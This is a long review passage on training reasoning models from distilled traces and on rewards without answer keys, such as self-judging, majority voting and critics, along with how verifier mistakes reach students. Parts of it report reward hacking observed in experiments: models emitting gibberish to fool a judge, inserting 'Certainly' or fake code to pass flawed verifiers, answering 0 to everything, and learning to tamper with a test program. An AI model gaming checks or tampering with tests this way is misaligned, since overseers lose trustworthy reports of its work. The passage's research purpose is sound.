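Lee, Lee and colleagues tested the simple hint in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (July 2026). They had Qwen3-8B write two traces per problem under each of two prompts. One prompt showed only the problem, and the other also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept 935 problems for which both prompts had produced a correct trace, then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on each prompt's traces. The two sets of traces therefore covered the same problems, came from the same model and matched in correctness.

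The table gives averages over three training runs. For the last row, Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with programming problems, showing the writer a reference program.

| Test | Answer hidden from writer | Answer shown | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH500 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |
| MBPP+ (short programs) | 68.3 | 58.8 | 9.5 |

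Qwen3-8B already scored 95.2 on MATH500 before training. Training on traces written without the answer left that score unchanged, but training on traces written with the answer lowered it substantially. The latter traces caused no loss on the easiest MATH500 problems and no clear loss on two multiple-choice benchmarks, where the student picks an option and has less to derive.

Lee and colleagues attribute the damage to where the answer appears in the trace. They count a trace as answer-first if it states the correct answer within the first fifth of the reasoning. This was true of 47.4 per cent of traces written with the answer and 26.6 per cent of those written without it. Traces written without the answer can be answer-first because a model can solve a problem quickly and then spend a long time checking. The student trained on traces written with the answer learned to state its own answers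 early. When it solved MATH500 problems without being given the answers, 48.7 per cent of its solutions stated their final answer early, compared with 36.5 per cent for the student trained on the other traces. It also failed to produce an answer within the token limit on 7.4 per cent of problems, compared with 0.4 per cent for the other student.

Three further experiments support this explanation:

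- Traces written with the answer were shorter. Cutting the other traces to the same length still gave a student that scored 95.0, so length isn't the cause.
- In one run, a student trained only on the answer-first traces from the damaging set scored 64.2, and one trained on the rest scored 86.2. Students trained on the other set's traces for the same two groups of problems scored 94.0 and 94.8.
- Deleting the line that first states the answer, typically 1.4 per cent of the trace, raised the 64.2 to 88.8.

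Most of the damage came from asking the writer to justify a conclusion, rather than from showing it the answer. With the answer still visible, telling the writer to derive the result first and reveal it only at the end cut the MATH500 loss to 4.3 points. Two more neutral prompts cut it to 1.3 and 0.7 points.

A developer can estimate the damage before training anything by having a model write traces with and without the answer, then comparing the answer-first rates. Across eight models, the difference in rates had a correlation of 0.96 with the later loss on MATH500, though with so few models the confidence interval runs from 0.79 to 0.99. Lee and colleagues dropped a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, because both of its fine-tuned versions broke down. They also predicted a loss of 17.4 points for an Nvidia model they had not yet trained, and then measured a loss of 17.6.

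The main experiment uses only problems that the model can solve unaided, whereas STaR gives the model hints on problems it failed to solve. Lee and colleagues also tried STaR's approach, adding hinted traces for failed problems to a set of unaided traces. Qwen3-8B scored 91.2 with the hinted traces and 95.2 without them. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student scored 90.7 with them and 92.2 without, both well above its starting score of 79.6.

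The hint may have helped in 2022 because Zelikman and colleagues started with a model that could hardly reason. Its mistakes did little harm, and almost any sensible rationale was an improvement. A modern reasoning model already reasons well, and training it on a few hundred explanations worked backward from the answer can disrupt that. By contrast, Yu and colleagues' student models learned nearly as much from incorrect traces as from correct ones when a competent model wrote the incorrect traces without seeing the answer.

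### Models that teach themselves from a reference solution

Self-distillation is a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is a copy of the student. The teacher's prompt includes extra information that the student doesn't see, such as a reference solution. The teacher only scores text that the student has written.

Suppose that seeing the solution turned the copy into the ideal teacher π* from the earlier formula, with the current student π as its starting model. The token rewards for an attempt would then add up to R(y) ÷ β plus a constant that depends only on the problem and doesn't affect the expected update. The student would move in exactly the direction that raises its pass rate, without a verifier.

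In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (October 2026), Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues tested whether real self-teachers come close to this by rerunning two published methods on Qwen3 models and one Olmo model. On-policy self-distillation (OPSD) shows the copy a reference solution. Self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO) shows it one of the student's successful attempts, along with error messages.

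SDPO's original coding results came from training and testing on the same LiveCodeBench problems, with only some of the test cases held back. Adhinarta and colleagues held back whole problems instead. After 200 steps, SDPO had raised Qwen3-8B's score by 18.4 points on the hidden tests for problems it had trained on, but lowered it by 2.5 points on new problems. GRPO raised the score on new problems by 3.7 points. In science, SDPO did about as well as GRPO on the subject it trained on, but its average on the other subjects and on tool use fell by between 7.1 and 16.6 points, while GRPO's rose slightly. SDPO did better outside its training domain only after training on tool use.

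For OPSD, they removed the reference solution or replaced it with the solution to a different problem. In the original method, the teacher is a copy of the model with extended thinking switched on, and the student has it switched off. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average score over three mathematics competitions with thinking off, which was 19.3 before training.

| Solution in the copy's prompt | Copy thinks | Copy doesn't think |
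|---|---|---|
| The right one | 33.1 | 19.5 |
| None | 44.6 | 20.4 |
| One for another problem | 33.2 | 19.1 |

The student improved only when the copy was thinking, and it improved most when the copy was given no solution. It learned to think at length in a mode meant for short answers. The reference solution did better than the alternatives in a few settings, but always by less than one point.

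Adhinarta and colleagues also compared the direction of each method's first update with the direction that would raise the pass rate on unseen problems. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions. On mathematics with Qwen3-8B, GRPO scored 0.12 and OPSD with the right solution scored −0.16. On code, GRPO scored 0.12 and SDPO scored −0.17. These results are good evidence against the ideal-teacher theory, but the first update's score predicts the results of a full training run poorly, because OPSD with a thinking copy raised accuracy despite its negative score.

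They list several failures that other groups have reported:

- A copy that can see the solution seldom writes words such as "wait" or "perhaps", so the student learns to stop correcting itself and its traces become too short.
- The copy doesn't reliably separate the student's correct attempts from its incorrect ones, and strongly favours text that resembles the reference.
- Information from the reference leaks into the student's training.
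- Students do badly on unfamiliar subjects, and when they train on a series of tasks in turn.

The tests cover only two methods and models of up to 14 billion parameters. Adhinarta and colleagues left out newer variants that keep GRPO's reward and use the copy only to adjust how much each token counts.

### What the filter measures when the answer is in view

If a model solves a problem unaided once in a thousand attempts, passing the verifier conveys about 10 bits of information. If the prompt contains the answer and 99 per cent of traces end in it, a pass conveys about 0.01 bits. The verifier still compares the final answer with ground truth, but a match now shows only that the model copied the answer from its prompt, not that it solved the problem.

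All the programming traces that Lee and colleagues kept passed their tests, but 92.1 per cent of those written with the reference program in view copied a fragment of it word for word, compared with 12.2 per cent of the others. Korman's filter and Cetin and colleagues' S are also vulnerable to copying, because a student can reach any answer that the trace contains.

The more successful methods therefore keep the trace close to what a model would write without the answer. Cetin and colleagues penalize tokens that a student model would consider improbable without seeing the answer, and Korman trains the inverse model on traces that the student wrote unaided. These safeguards are weakest on the problems where a developer most needs to supply the answer, because if the model has never solved a problem unaided, it has no solution of its own to compare the trace with.

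## Training on traces without an answer key

If nobody had worked out the sum of the primes below 20, a developer could still sample the four attempts but would not have the answer, 77, to check them against. Researchers have tried three substitutes: the model's own grade for each attempt, a vote among the attempts, and a critic trained to distinguish the model's answers from an expert's. All three can raise scores. But to replace the reward, a method must also start with a model, judge or expert not already shaped by answer checks.

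### A model that marks its own solutions

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, took Qwen3 models that had finished their normal training and gave them about 88,000 OpenThoughts questions without the answers. There is one round of training:

1. The model writes eight solutions to a question, and the software drops any that are unfinished or lack a final answer.
2. The model reads a solution without its question, guesses the question, and then judges whether the guess matches the real one.
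3. Under a second prompt, the model looks for errors of fact, arithmetic or logic. Under a third, it decides whether the solution is complete and correct.
4. The model repeats each of the three checks five times, and a solution must pass all 15.
5. Lee and Liang fine-tune the model on the first solution to each question that passes.

Guessing the question from an attempt can expose a mistake. Attempt 2 left out 2 and reached 75, the correct sum of the odd primes below 20. A model that saw only this attempt might guess that the question asked for that sum, and comparing the guess with the actual question would reveal the mistake. The mistake in attempt 3 is harder to catch because a model that counts 1 as a prime when solving the problem will probably do the same when judging it.

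The table shows the percentage of problems solved before and after training. HMMT is another mathematics contest, and HLE is a set of expert-level academic questions.

| Test | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 9.7 → 12.7 | 59.3 → 69.3 | 62.0 → 64.7 |
| HMMT 2025 | 6.7 → 10.0 | 39.3 → 46.0 | 42.3 → 48.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 16.7 → 26.4 | 50.8 → 60.4 | 61.1 → 63.1 |
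| HLE | 12.3 → 11.4 | 8.5 → 10.0 | 8.7 → 12.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 9.0 → 11.3 | 45.1 → 49.0 | 38.6 → 42.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10.1 → 11.9 | 37.5 → 41.9 | 32.4 → 38.2 |

The abstract's 16.7-point gain in mathematics is the sum of the 4-billion-parameter model's gains on two tests; the average gain is 8.4 points. The smallest model's jump on GPQA Diamond may reflect little improvement in science, since the model started below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing on four-option questions.

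Some of the improvement doesn't depend on the judging. Lee and Liang also trained the 4-billion-parameter model on unfiltered solutions, and on eight other filtered files made with fewer solutions or fewer repeated checks. These are the gains in points, averaged over the two tests in each subject:

| Training file | Mathematics | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | +2.4 | +3.3 | −1.6 |
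| Eight other filtered files, on average | +3.4 | +3.4 | +2.1 |
| Eight solutions, five repeats | +8.4 | +5.6 | +4.2 |

In code, every filtered file gave better results than the unfiltered one, which is good evidence that the model's verdicts were useful. In mathematics and science, a typical filter added a point or less. The best mathematics result may be partly luck, because the gain on AIME 2026 was 10 points with five repeats but 1.7 with three.

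It is surprising that the unfiltered solutions helped, because fine-tuning a model on a fair sample of its own output gives every trace the same weight, which makes the expected first update zero. But the software had made this sample slightly biased by removing unfinished solutions and sampling a little less randomly than the model's own probabilities. Training on it probably taught the model to finish its answers and to favour its likelier choices.

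A stricter judge isn't always better. With only one solution per question, five repeats left too few examples, and the average gain in mathematics fell to 1.5 points. Lee and Liang warn that the method can reinforce systematic mistakes and make a model more confident in flawed reasoning. They don't report results for the same training with a true verifier.

These results do not show that training without an answer key can replace training on verified answers, because the starting models had already benefited from answer checks. Alibaba distilled Qwen3 models of these sizes from teachers trained on verified answers, so those checks had shaped the models used to write and judge the solutions.

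### Rewarding the most common answer

A vote needs no judge. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models this way:

1. The current model writes 64 solutions to a problem.
2. The software extracts the final answers and treats the most common one as correct.
3. A solution earns 1 if its answer matches and 0 if it doesn't.
4. GRPO updates the model on 32 of the solutions, and the updated model casts the next vote.

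In the four attempts at the primes problem, 77 appears twice and 75 and 78 once each. The vote therefore gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the same rewards as the answer key.

Zuo and colleagues trained on the test questions themselves, without their answers. The table shows pass@1 before and after, in per cent:

| Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (base) | 7.7 → 15.8 | 32.7 → 73.0 |
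| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (base) | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 |
| DeepSeek's 8B Llama student | 51.7 → 69.2 | 89.6 → 90.9 |

They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the true answers to MATH500, and its accuracy throughout training was only slightly higher than when it was trained on the vote. A model trained on one benchmark also improved on the others, so it wasn't just memorising answers.

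The largest gains are partly due to the untrained models' low scores. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored lower on the easiest level of MATH500 (25.9 per cent) than on the middle one (36.3 per cent), which suggests something other than mathematical ability was holding it back. Training on the easiest level cut its average response there from 2,339 tokens to 624. Kim and colleagues measured 62.6 per cent on MATH500 for the same untrained model, and from that starting point the vote added about 10 points rather than 40.

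A wrong vote can still give most attempts the correct reward. When a model's answers are scattered, most wrong answers also differ from the wrong label, so they correctly earn 0. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the vote found the right answer to only 37 per cent of the problems, yet 92 per cent of the rewards were correct. The 92 per cent overstates how well the method works, because the model solved only about 13 per cent of the problems per attempt, and giving every attempt 0 would have been right about 87 per cent of the time. Whenever the label is wrong, attempts with the most common wrong answer earn 1 and any correct attempt earns 0.

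### When the majority is wrong

Suppose a model answers 75 in 40 per cent of its attempts at the primes problem and 77 in 30 per cent. Under the idealized formula for reinforcement learning with β = 0.5, one round of training on the majority vote raises the share of 75 to 83 per cent and cuts the share of 77 to 8 per cent. After a second round, the shares are 97 and 1 per cent. He, Zuo and colleagues prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) that the majority answer's share converges to 100 per cent if the majority never changes and training keeps increasing its share. Sampling more attempts doesn't help when the model's most common answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this problem from a vote that misses the most common answer by chance, which more samples can fix.

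He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a public mathematics dataset, once with rewards based on votes and once with rewards based on true answers. Voting matched or beat the true answers early on. Later, the reward from voting kept rising while benchmark scores and the accuracy of the rewards fell. Even with the most stable settings they could find, training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a similar sharp decline in three Qwen models trained on MATH.

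*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme case. After 846 steps of training on science questions with rewards based on voting among its own attempts, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered 0 to unrelated problems, so all its attempts agreed and earned full reward. On one problem, its reasoning reached the correct answer, 68.4 grams of sucrose, but it still gave 0 as its final answer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) predicts that voting will provide a useful signal only while it identifies better answers than a single attempt does, which it cannot do when the model always answers 0.

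Developers can guard against wrong majority answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only under strict conditions and uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to correct popular wrong answers, which restores a check from outside the model.

The best defence of voting is *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026). They argue that the convergence proof covers one problem at a time, whereas real training adds up updates from hundreds of problems and applies them to shared weights. In their measurements, a problem's own update accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore matters mainly if its update points in the same direction as the updates from other wrong labels.

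Random errors show why. If each reward r has a probability ε of flipping, its expected value is:

(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε)r

GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the constant ε. This leaves the correct update multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so the model moves in the right direction with a smaller step. The shared signal grows in proportion to the number of problems in the batch, while the random noise grows only with the square root of that number.

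Wilson and colleagues confirmed this on real gradients. Flipping 20 per cent of the true rewards at random left the expected direction of the update unchanged. They also flipped the same share by a rule that took the reward from the longest correct solutions and gave it to the shortest wrong ones. This cut the update's cosine similarity with the correct direction to 0.29, and when the rule flipped 31 per cent of rewards, the update pointed slightly the wrong way. In all five models tested, majority-vote errors behaved like the random flips. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the update still raised the expected true reward on 82 per cent of them.

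He and colleagues saw a similar effect. They trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence instead of votes. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, right or wrong. But training it on any one of six problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong solutions taught it to solve two other problems correctly.

The two groups' results are compatible because Wilson and colleagues followed training for only 20 steps, and He and colleagues saw the collapse much later. Even within those 20 steps, the errors from successive steps shared a slight common direction and accumulated a little faster than expected by chance. Answering 0 to everything is an error that every problem shares, so no batch size would cancel it.

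True answers also worked better than voting in the short run. After 20 steps on Qwen3-4B-Base, voting had raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH500 by 23.7 points, and true answers had raised it by 26.2. The majority answer among 64 attempts was right on 74.7 per cent of problems before training, 77.2 per cent after training with voting, and 84.5 per cent after training with true answers. Voting mostly taught the model to give its existing majority answer on the first attempt, while true answers more often changed the majority answer.

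### A critic trained against the reasoner

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, return to the older hope of recovering a reward from expert behaviour. They have expert answers without any reasoning, and one model plays both the reasoner and a critic:

1. The reasoner writes a trace and an answer.
2. The critic sees the question, the expert's answer and the reasoner's answer. It reasons about them, then either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie.
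3. The critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a mistake.
4. The reasoner earns 1 if the critic picks its answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise.
5. GRPO updates the shared weights on both roles.

If the reasoner and the expert both answer 77, the critic should declare a tie. If the reasoner answers 75, the critic has to work out which answer is better, and declaring a tie earns it more on average unless it is over 55 per cent sure of its choice.

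Cai and colleagues started from instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. In their version of Countdown, the target is always 24. DeepMath is a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems. Scores are percentages:

| Task and model size | Untrained | SFT on expert answers | Critic | True verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
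| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4 | 39.0 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

The critic provided 94 per cent of the verifier's gain on Countdown and 55 to 60 per cent on DeepMath. It can also compare new attempts when no expert answer is available, an ability that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't teach. Using the critic to choose among 16 attempts in a knockout tournament raised the 7-billion-parameter model's DeepMath score from 57.8 to 68.4.

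Training the two roles against each other is unstable. The reasoner can cycle through tricks that the critic no longer detects, so half of the critic's examples come from a store of old answers. Without the store, the critic's rewards fluctuated widely after about 300 steps, and it ended up declaring ties. A critic that gave its verdict without first reasoning also declared only ties, which left the reasoner with no training signal.

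Cai and colleagues' mathematical data depends on answer checks, although they say their approach doesn't depend on a verifier-trained teacher. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the Countdown demonstrations, and Cai and colleagues discarded the puzzles it couldn't solve. GPT-5 was probably trained with answer checks too, given how OpenAI trained o1. On DeepMath, the expert answers are the dataset's reference answers, so the method still uses an answer key, and the critic replaces only the program that compares answers with it.

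The paper's third task, writing poetry, is a better case of learning without ground truth because a poem has no correct answer. The expert examples were about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation, and GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each. As the judge, GPT-5 chose the trained 7-billion-parameter model's poem over the expert's in 25.0 per cent of comparisons, compared with 1.2 per cent before training and 5.9 per cent after SFT. Training was less stable here, and rewards rose and fell repeatedly. The lack of a correct answer also means there is no verifier-trained model to compare this one with.

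### Answer checks in the models' past

Applying the same test to every experiment gives this picture:

| Experiment | Starting model | Earlier answer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Self-judging | Post-trained Qwen3 | Yes, in the teachers' training |
| Voting | DeepSeek's Llama student | Yes, in the teacher's training and the data filter |
| Voting | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Yes, in its post-training data |
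| Voting | Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 base models | None after pretraining; unknown before |
| Critic, Countdown and DeepMath | Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | Yes, in the expert answers and the model's post-training |
| Critic, poetry | Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | None in the poems; yes in the model's post-training |

The instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models had both been trained on checked answers. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports filtering step-by-step mathematics solutions by whether they reached the correct answer. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes selecting training responses by matching answers and executing programs.

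That leaves the base models as the best candidates for replacement, but their pretraining text may include traces from models trained on checked answers. Release dates give a rough idea of how likely this is. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in 2024, when OpenAI was hiding o1's traces and DeepSeek hadn't yet released R1. The pretraining text for Qwen2.5 can't have included many long traces of that kind, although it may have included shorter solutions that someone had filtered with an answer key. The Qwen3 base models came out in 2025, after R1's traces had spread, and Lee and Liang note that Alibaba used synthetic mathematics and code data to build Qwen3. It is unclear how much of that data came from models trained on answer checks.

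These results may show that a model's own judgement is now sufficient in some domains. Self-judging improved the two larger Qwen3 models on all six tests, and in a short run voting came within three points of true answers on single attempts. The results may instead show that these methods only amplify an ability the model had already gained from ground truth. Long runs collapsed, and voting's gains on MATH500 shrank from 45 points on the easiest level to 17 on the hardest, as one would expect if the model can only build on what it can already partly do.

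The evidence for amplification is strong, but it doesn't show that the ability must first come from answer checks. The Qwen2.5 base models may have acquired it from human writing, in which most worked solutions are presumably correct. Wilson and colleagues add that Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so some of the gains may come from habits that almost any reinforcement learning would bring out. The Llama model's 15-point gain on MATH500 makes it less likely that this is peculiar to Qwen.

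None of the base-model runs has yet matched a long run with a verifier. Voting raised Qwen2.5-32B to 24.0 per cent on AIME 2024, even though the model trained on those same questions, while DeepSeek's reinforcement learning with answer checks raised the same base model to 47.0 per cent. The comparison is rough, because Zuo and colleagues limited responses to 3,072 tokens and DeepSeek trained for more than 10,000 steps.

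## How mistakes in answer checking reach the student

An answer key can be wrong, and so can the program that compares answers with it. Either kind of mistake can reach the student through filtering, where it drops one good trace or keeps one bad one. It can also reach the student through the teacher's training, where it changes the teacher and so may affect every trace the teacher writes afterwards, including the correct ones.

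| Mistake | Example from the primes problem | Effect on the teacher's training | Effect on the trace filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer rejected for its format | The checker rejects "77." because of the full stop | Makes a correct trace less likely | Drops a correct trace |
| Wrong answer accepted | A loose checker accepts 78 | Makes the error more likely | Keeps a wrong trace |
| Wrong reference answer | The key says 75 | Rewards attempt 2 and penalizes attempts 1 and 4 | Keeps attempt 2 and drops 1 and 4 |
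| Weak test set | A program that treats every odd number from 3 up as prime passes, because no test uses a limit above 9 | Makes the faulty program more likely | Keeps the faulty program |
| Right answer, faulty steps | Attempt 4 reaches 77 with a wrong list | Rewards the faulty steps along with the answer | Keeps the faulty steps |

Any of these mistakes can happen at both stages if the developer uses the same checks twice, but the checks often differ. Hugging Face's *Open R1* describes using a Llama model to recover correct answers that its answer-matching program couldn't read. This fixes some of the filter's mistakes but none of those DeepSeek's verifier made while R1 was training.

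### Right answers rejected

Programs that compare mathematical answers by fixed rules rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject many right ones. They can, for example, fail to match "180 minutes" with "3 hours". Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three such programs on answers from DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, using GPT-4o's judgements as the standard. Over 99 per cent of the answers that passed were correct, but the programs recognised only 86 per cent of correct answers on average, and 78 per cent on a harder dataset.

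In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had two language models recheck 226,000 answers that a widely used checker had rejected. The two models agreed that 38.5 per cent of these rejected answers were correct, although the abstract suggests that the figure is a share of all answers. The most common cause of the mistaken rejections was ordinary words in the answer or the reference.

Checkers sometimes reject correct answers for trivial reasons. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning, and four checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the rewrites. For one popular library on its default settings, whitespace and punctuation caused 93 per cent of the failures. Xin constructed the rewrites instead of sampling them from a model, so these rates don't show how often such failures happen in training.

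In reinforcement learning, false rejections waste a problem when they make every attempt at it look wrong. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' runs, the checker found no correct attempt at 50 per cent of the problems, when only 35 per cent actually had none. Huang and colleagues measured the effect of false rejections by adding a small language model to recheck answers that the rules had rejected. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this second check averaged 57.3 per cent on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0 per cent with the rules alone.

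Verifier errors may also give the teacher odd habits. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in an otherwise perfect verifier for sums of decimals. When the verifier rejected correct answers containing a common formatting command, the models stopped using the command and eventually learned about as well as usual. When it rejected every response in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. A student would copy such habits even if it was never trained with the faulty verifier.

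When answer checking is used to filter traces, false rejections mainly shrink the training set. Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B* reports that replacing a strict answer-matching program with a language-model judge kept more traces and produced better students. Correct answers containing words or unusual notation are rejected more often, so the lost traces aren't a random sample. Xu and colleagues found that models trained only on easily checked answers did poorly on questions whose answers are hard to check.

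### Wrong answers accepted

Language-model judges recognise more right answers, but a model in training can learn to produce wrong answers that they accept. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their small judge, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of examples, and then used it in reinforcement learning. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o's scores for the same model's answers fell. The model had learned to answer with a single "{" or long gibberish. The original judge, though less accurate, did not cause this problem in that run, and neither did a judge that gives its verdict without written reasoning.

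A judge model's mistakes are more dangerous in the teacher's training than in the filter, because reinforcement learning repeatedly rewards whatever the judge wrongly accepts. A filter usually judges traces from a finished teacher that was never trained on its judgments. DeepSeek therefore took less risk by using V3 to judge some of the 800,000 examples than it would have by using V3's judgments as R1's reward.

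Fixed rules can also accept wrong answers. One of Xin's four checkers tolerates a relative error of 0.01 per cent, so it accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and none when the correct answer was smaller. Testing on AIME would not reveal this fault because its answers are too small.

The pattern of the errors can matter more than their number. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, flipping rewards at random only slowed training. But when the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model began writing imitation code with invented output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. When the verifier accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model put that word at the start of mostly sound solutions, and its accuracy levelled off below its usual maximum. The second model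 would be harder to catch as a teacher, because most of its traces would pass even a filter that checked answers perfectly, and students trained on them would also start with "Certainly".

### Wrong keys and weak tests

Zhu and Kang (*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems whose reference answers were all wrong. It scored 9 points lower on MATH500 than the same model trained on correct answers, and about the same as a model rewarded only for boxing its answer. When one in ten reference answers was wrong, the score fell by 1.5 points. Earlier studies had found much less damage, but at least 16 per cent of the supposedly wrong answers in one of their datasets turned out to be right.

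Answer keys in real datasets can also be unreliable. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions to translate into database queries, and had to correct 62 per cent. Five base models scored 5 to 12 points lower when trained on the uncorrected examples. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* found less harm from wrong answers. Most of its models did nearly as well as usual when up to 30 per cent of the answers were wrong, even though each wrong answer was the model's own most common mistake.

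A wrong reference answer probably does less harm when it is used to filter traces. A good teacher model seldom gives the same wrong answer, so the filter usually just removes the problem from the dataset.

Weak programming tests let through far more errors. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared public test collections with official contest verdicts. Of the programs by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that passed the tests in one collection, TACO, 61 per cent were correct, falling to 18 per cent on the hardest problems. For GPT-4o, the figures were 88 and 63 per cent.

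Researchers disagree about how much mistakes in answer checking harm training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models on 250 short Python tasks, once with about three tests per task and once with about a hundred different ones. In the main experiment, nearly half of the programs that passed the smaller set but failed the larger one were wrong, and the rest failed because of faults or ambiguities in the tests. Yet after 400 steps, the models trained with each set differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks. Before this training, the models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and training didn't make them more common.

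*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a similar result for repairs to real software. About a quarter of the repairs that passed were wrong, but adding tests brought no detectable improvement on new tasks. The added tests caught only a quarter of the wrong repairs, so this was a weak test of whether better checking helps. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports a clear benefit from fixing 4,889 test sets. Training with the fixed tests reached a score of 59.1 after 200 steps, while training with the originals never got above 55.5 in 350 steps. All of the original test sets accepted shortcuts, which may be why fixing them helped more.

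### How many wrong traces pass the filter

Suppose a teacher writes 1,000 traces, of which 60 per cent are correct. The verifier rejects 10 per cent of the correct ones and accepts 5 per cent of the wrong ones:

| | Written | Kept | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 540 | 60 |
| Wrong | 400 | 20 | 380 |
| Total | 1,000 | 560 | 440 |

Wrong traces make up 20 of the 560 kept, or about 3.6 per cent. In general, if p is the share of the teacher's traces that are correct, a the share of correct traces rejected and b the share of wrong traces accepted:

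wrong share of the file = (1 − p)b ÷ [(1 − p)b + p(1 − a)]

The share of kept traces that are wrong depends heavily on p, the teacher's success rate. With the same verifier and a teacher that is right 90 per cent of the time, only 0.6 per cent of the kept traces are wrong. On problems the teacher solves once in 50 attempts, the verifier keeps 18 correct traces and 49 wrong ones out of every 1,000 generated, so 73 per cent of the kept traces are wrong. This is why TACO's tests do so badly on hard problems, and why a developer can't judge a filter from its average error rate.

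A student can probably tolerate a 3.6 per cent rate of ordinary mistakes, given how well students learn from incorrect traces. It may be less tolerant of cheating. In *Countdown-Code*, a model can either solve a number puzzle or tamper with the program that tests its solution. Students learned to tamper when as little as 1 per cent of the traces in their distillation data contained tampering.

### Right answers with faulty steps

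Even a perfect verifier with a perfect answer key accepts attempt 4. How often flawed reasoning reaches a correct answer depends on the task. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), people checked the reasoning behind 117 correct answers to olympiad-style problems and found it sound in only 49.6 per cent. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found very few correct answers with flawed reasoning on MATH500, where a right answer is hard to reach by accident. But when models had to choose the better of two responses, three of them gave flawed reasons for a correct choice 26 to 44 per cent of the time.

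A model may also have memorized the answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes solutions that jump to the right answer without deriving it. Models could often guess the answers to these problems without reasoning, probably because they had seen them in pretraining. Rewarding the final answer reinforces such jumps.

Medical exam questions offer only a few options, but the reasoning behind an answer involves many factual claims. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 write two traces for each of 10,178 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They kept traces that ended in the correct option. When the teacher couldn't produce enough of these, they showed it the answer, and traces written this way make up 4.3 per cent of the set. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the traces.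 The student's accuracy on 1,273 test questions rose from 72.9 to 76.3 per cent, and from 74.7 to 84.1 per cent when the answer was chosen by a vote among 64 attempts.

To audit the reasoning, they took one trace per question and split it into steps. A language model, Kimi-K2.6, saw the question, the correct answer and a single step, with instructions to ignore tone and label only factual errors. Two clinical experts also labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them. The table gives the percentage of steps containing an error, leaving out those labelled uncertain:

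| Writer | Kimi, all questions | Kimi, both students right | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 30.6 | 22.1 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Student after distillation | 50.3 | 37.5 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
| Teacher | 17.3 | not reported | 4.4 | 8.3 |

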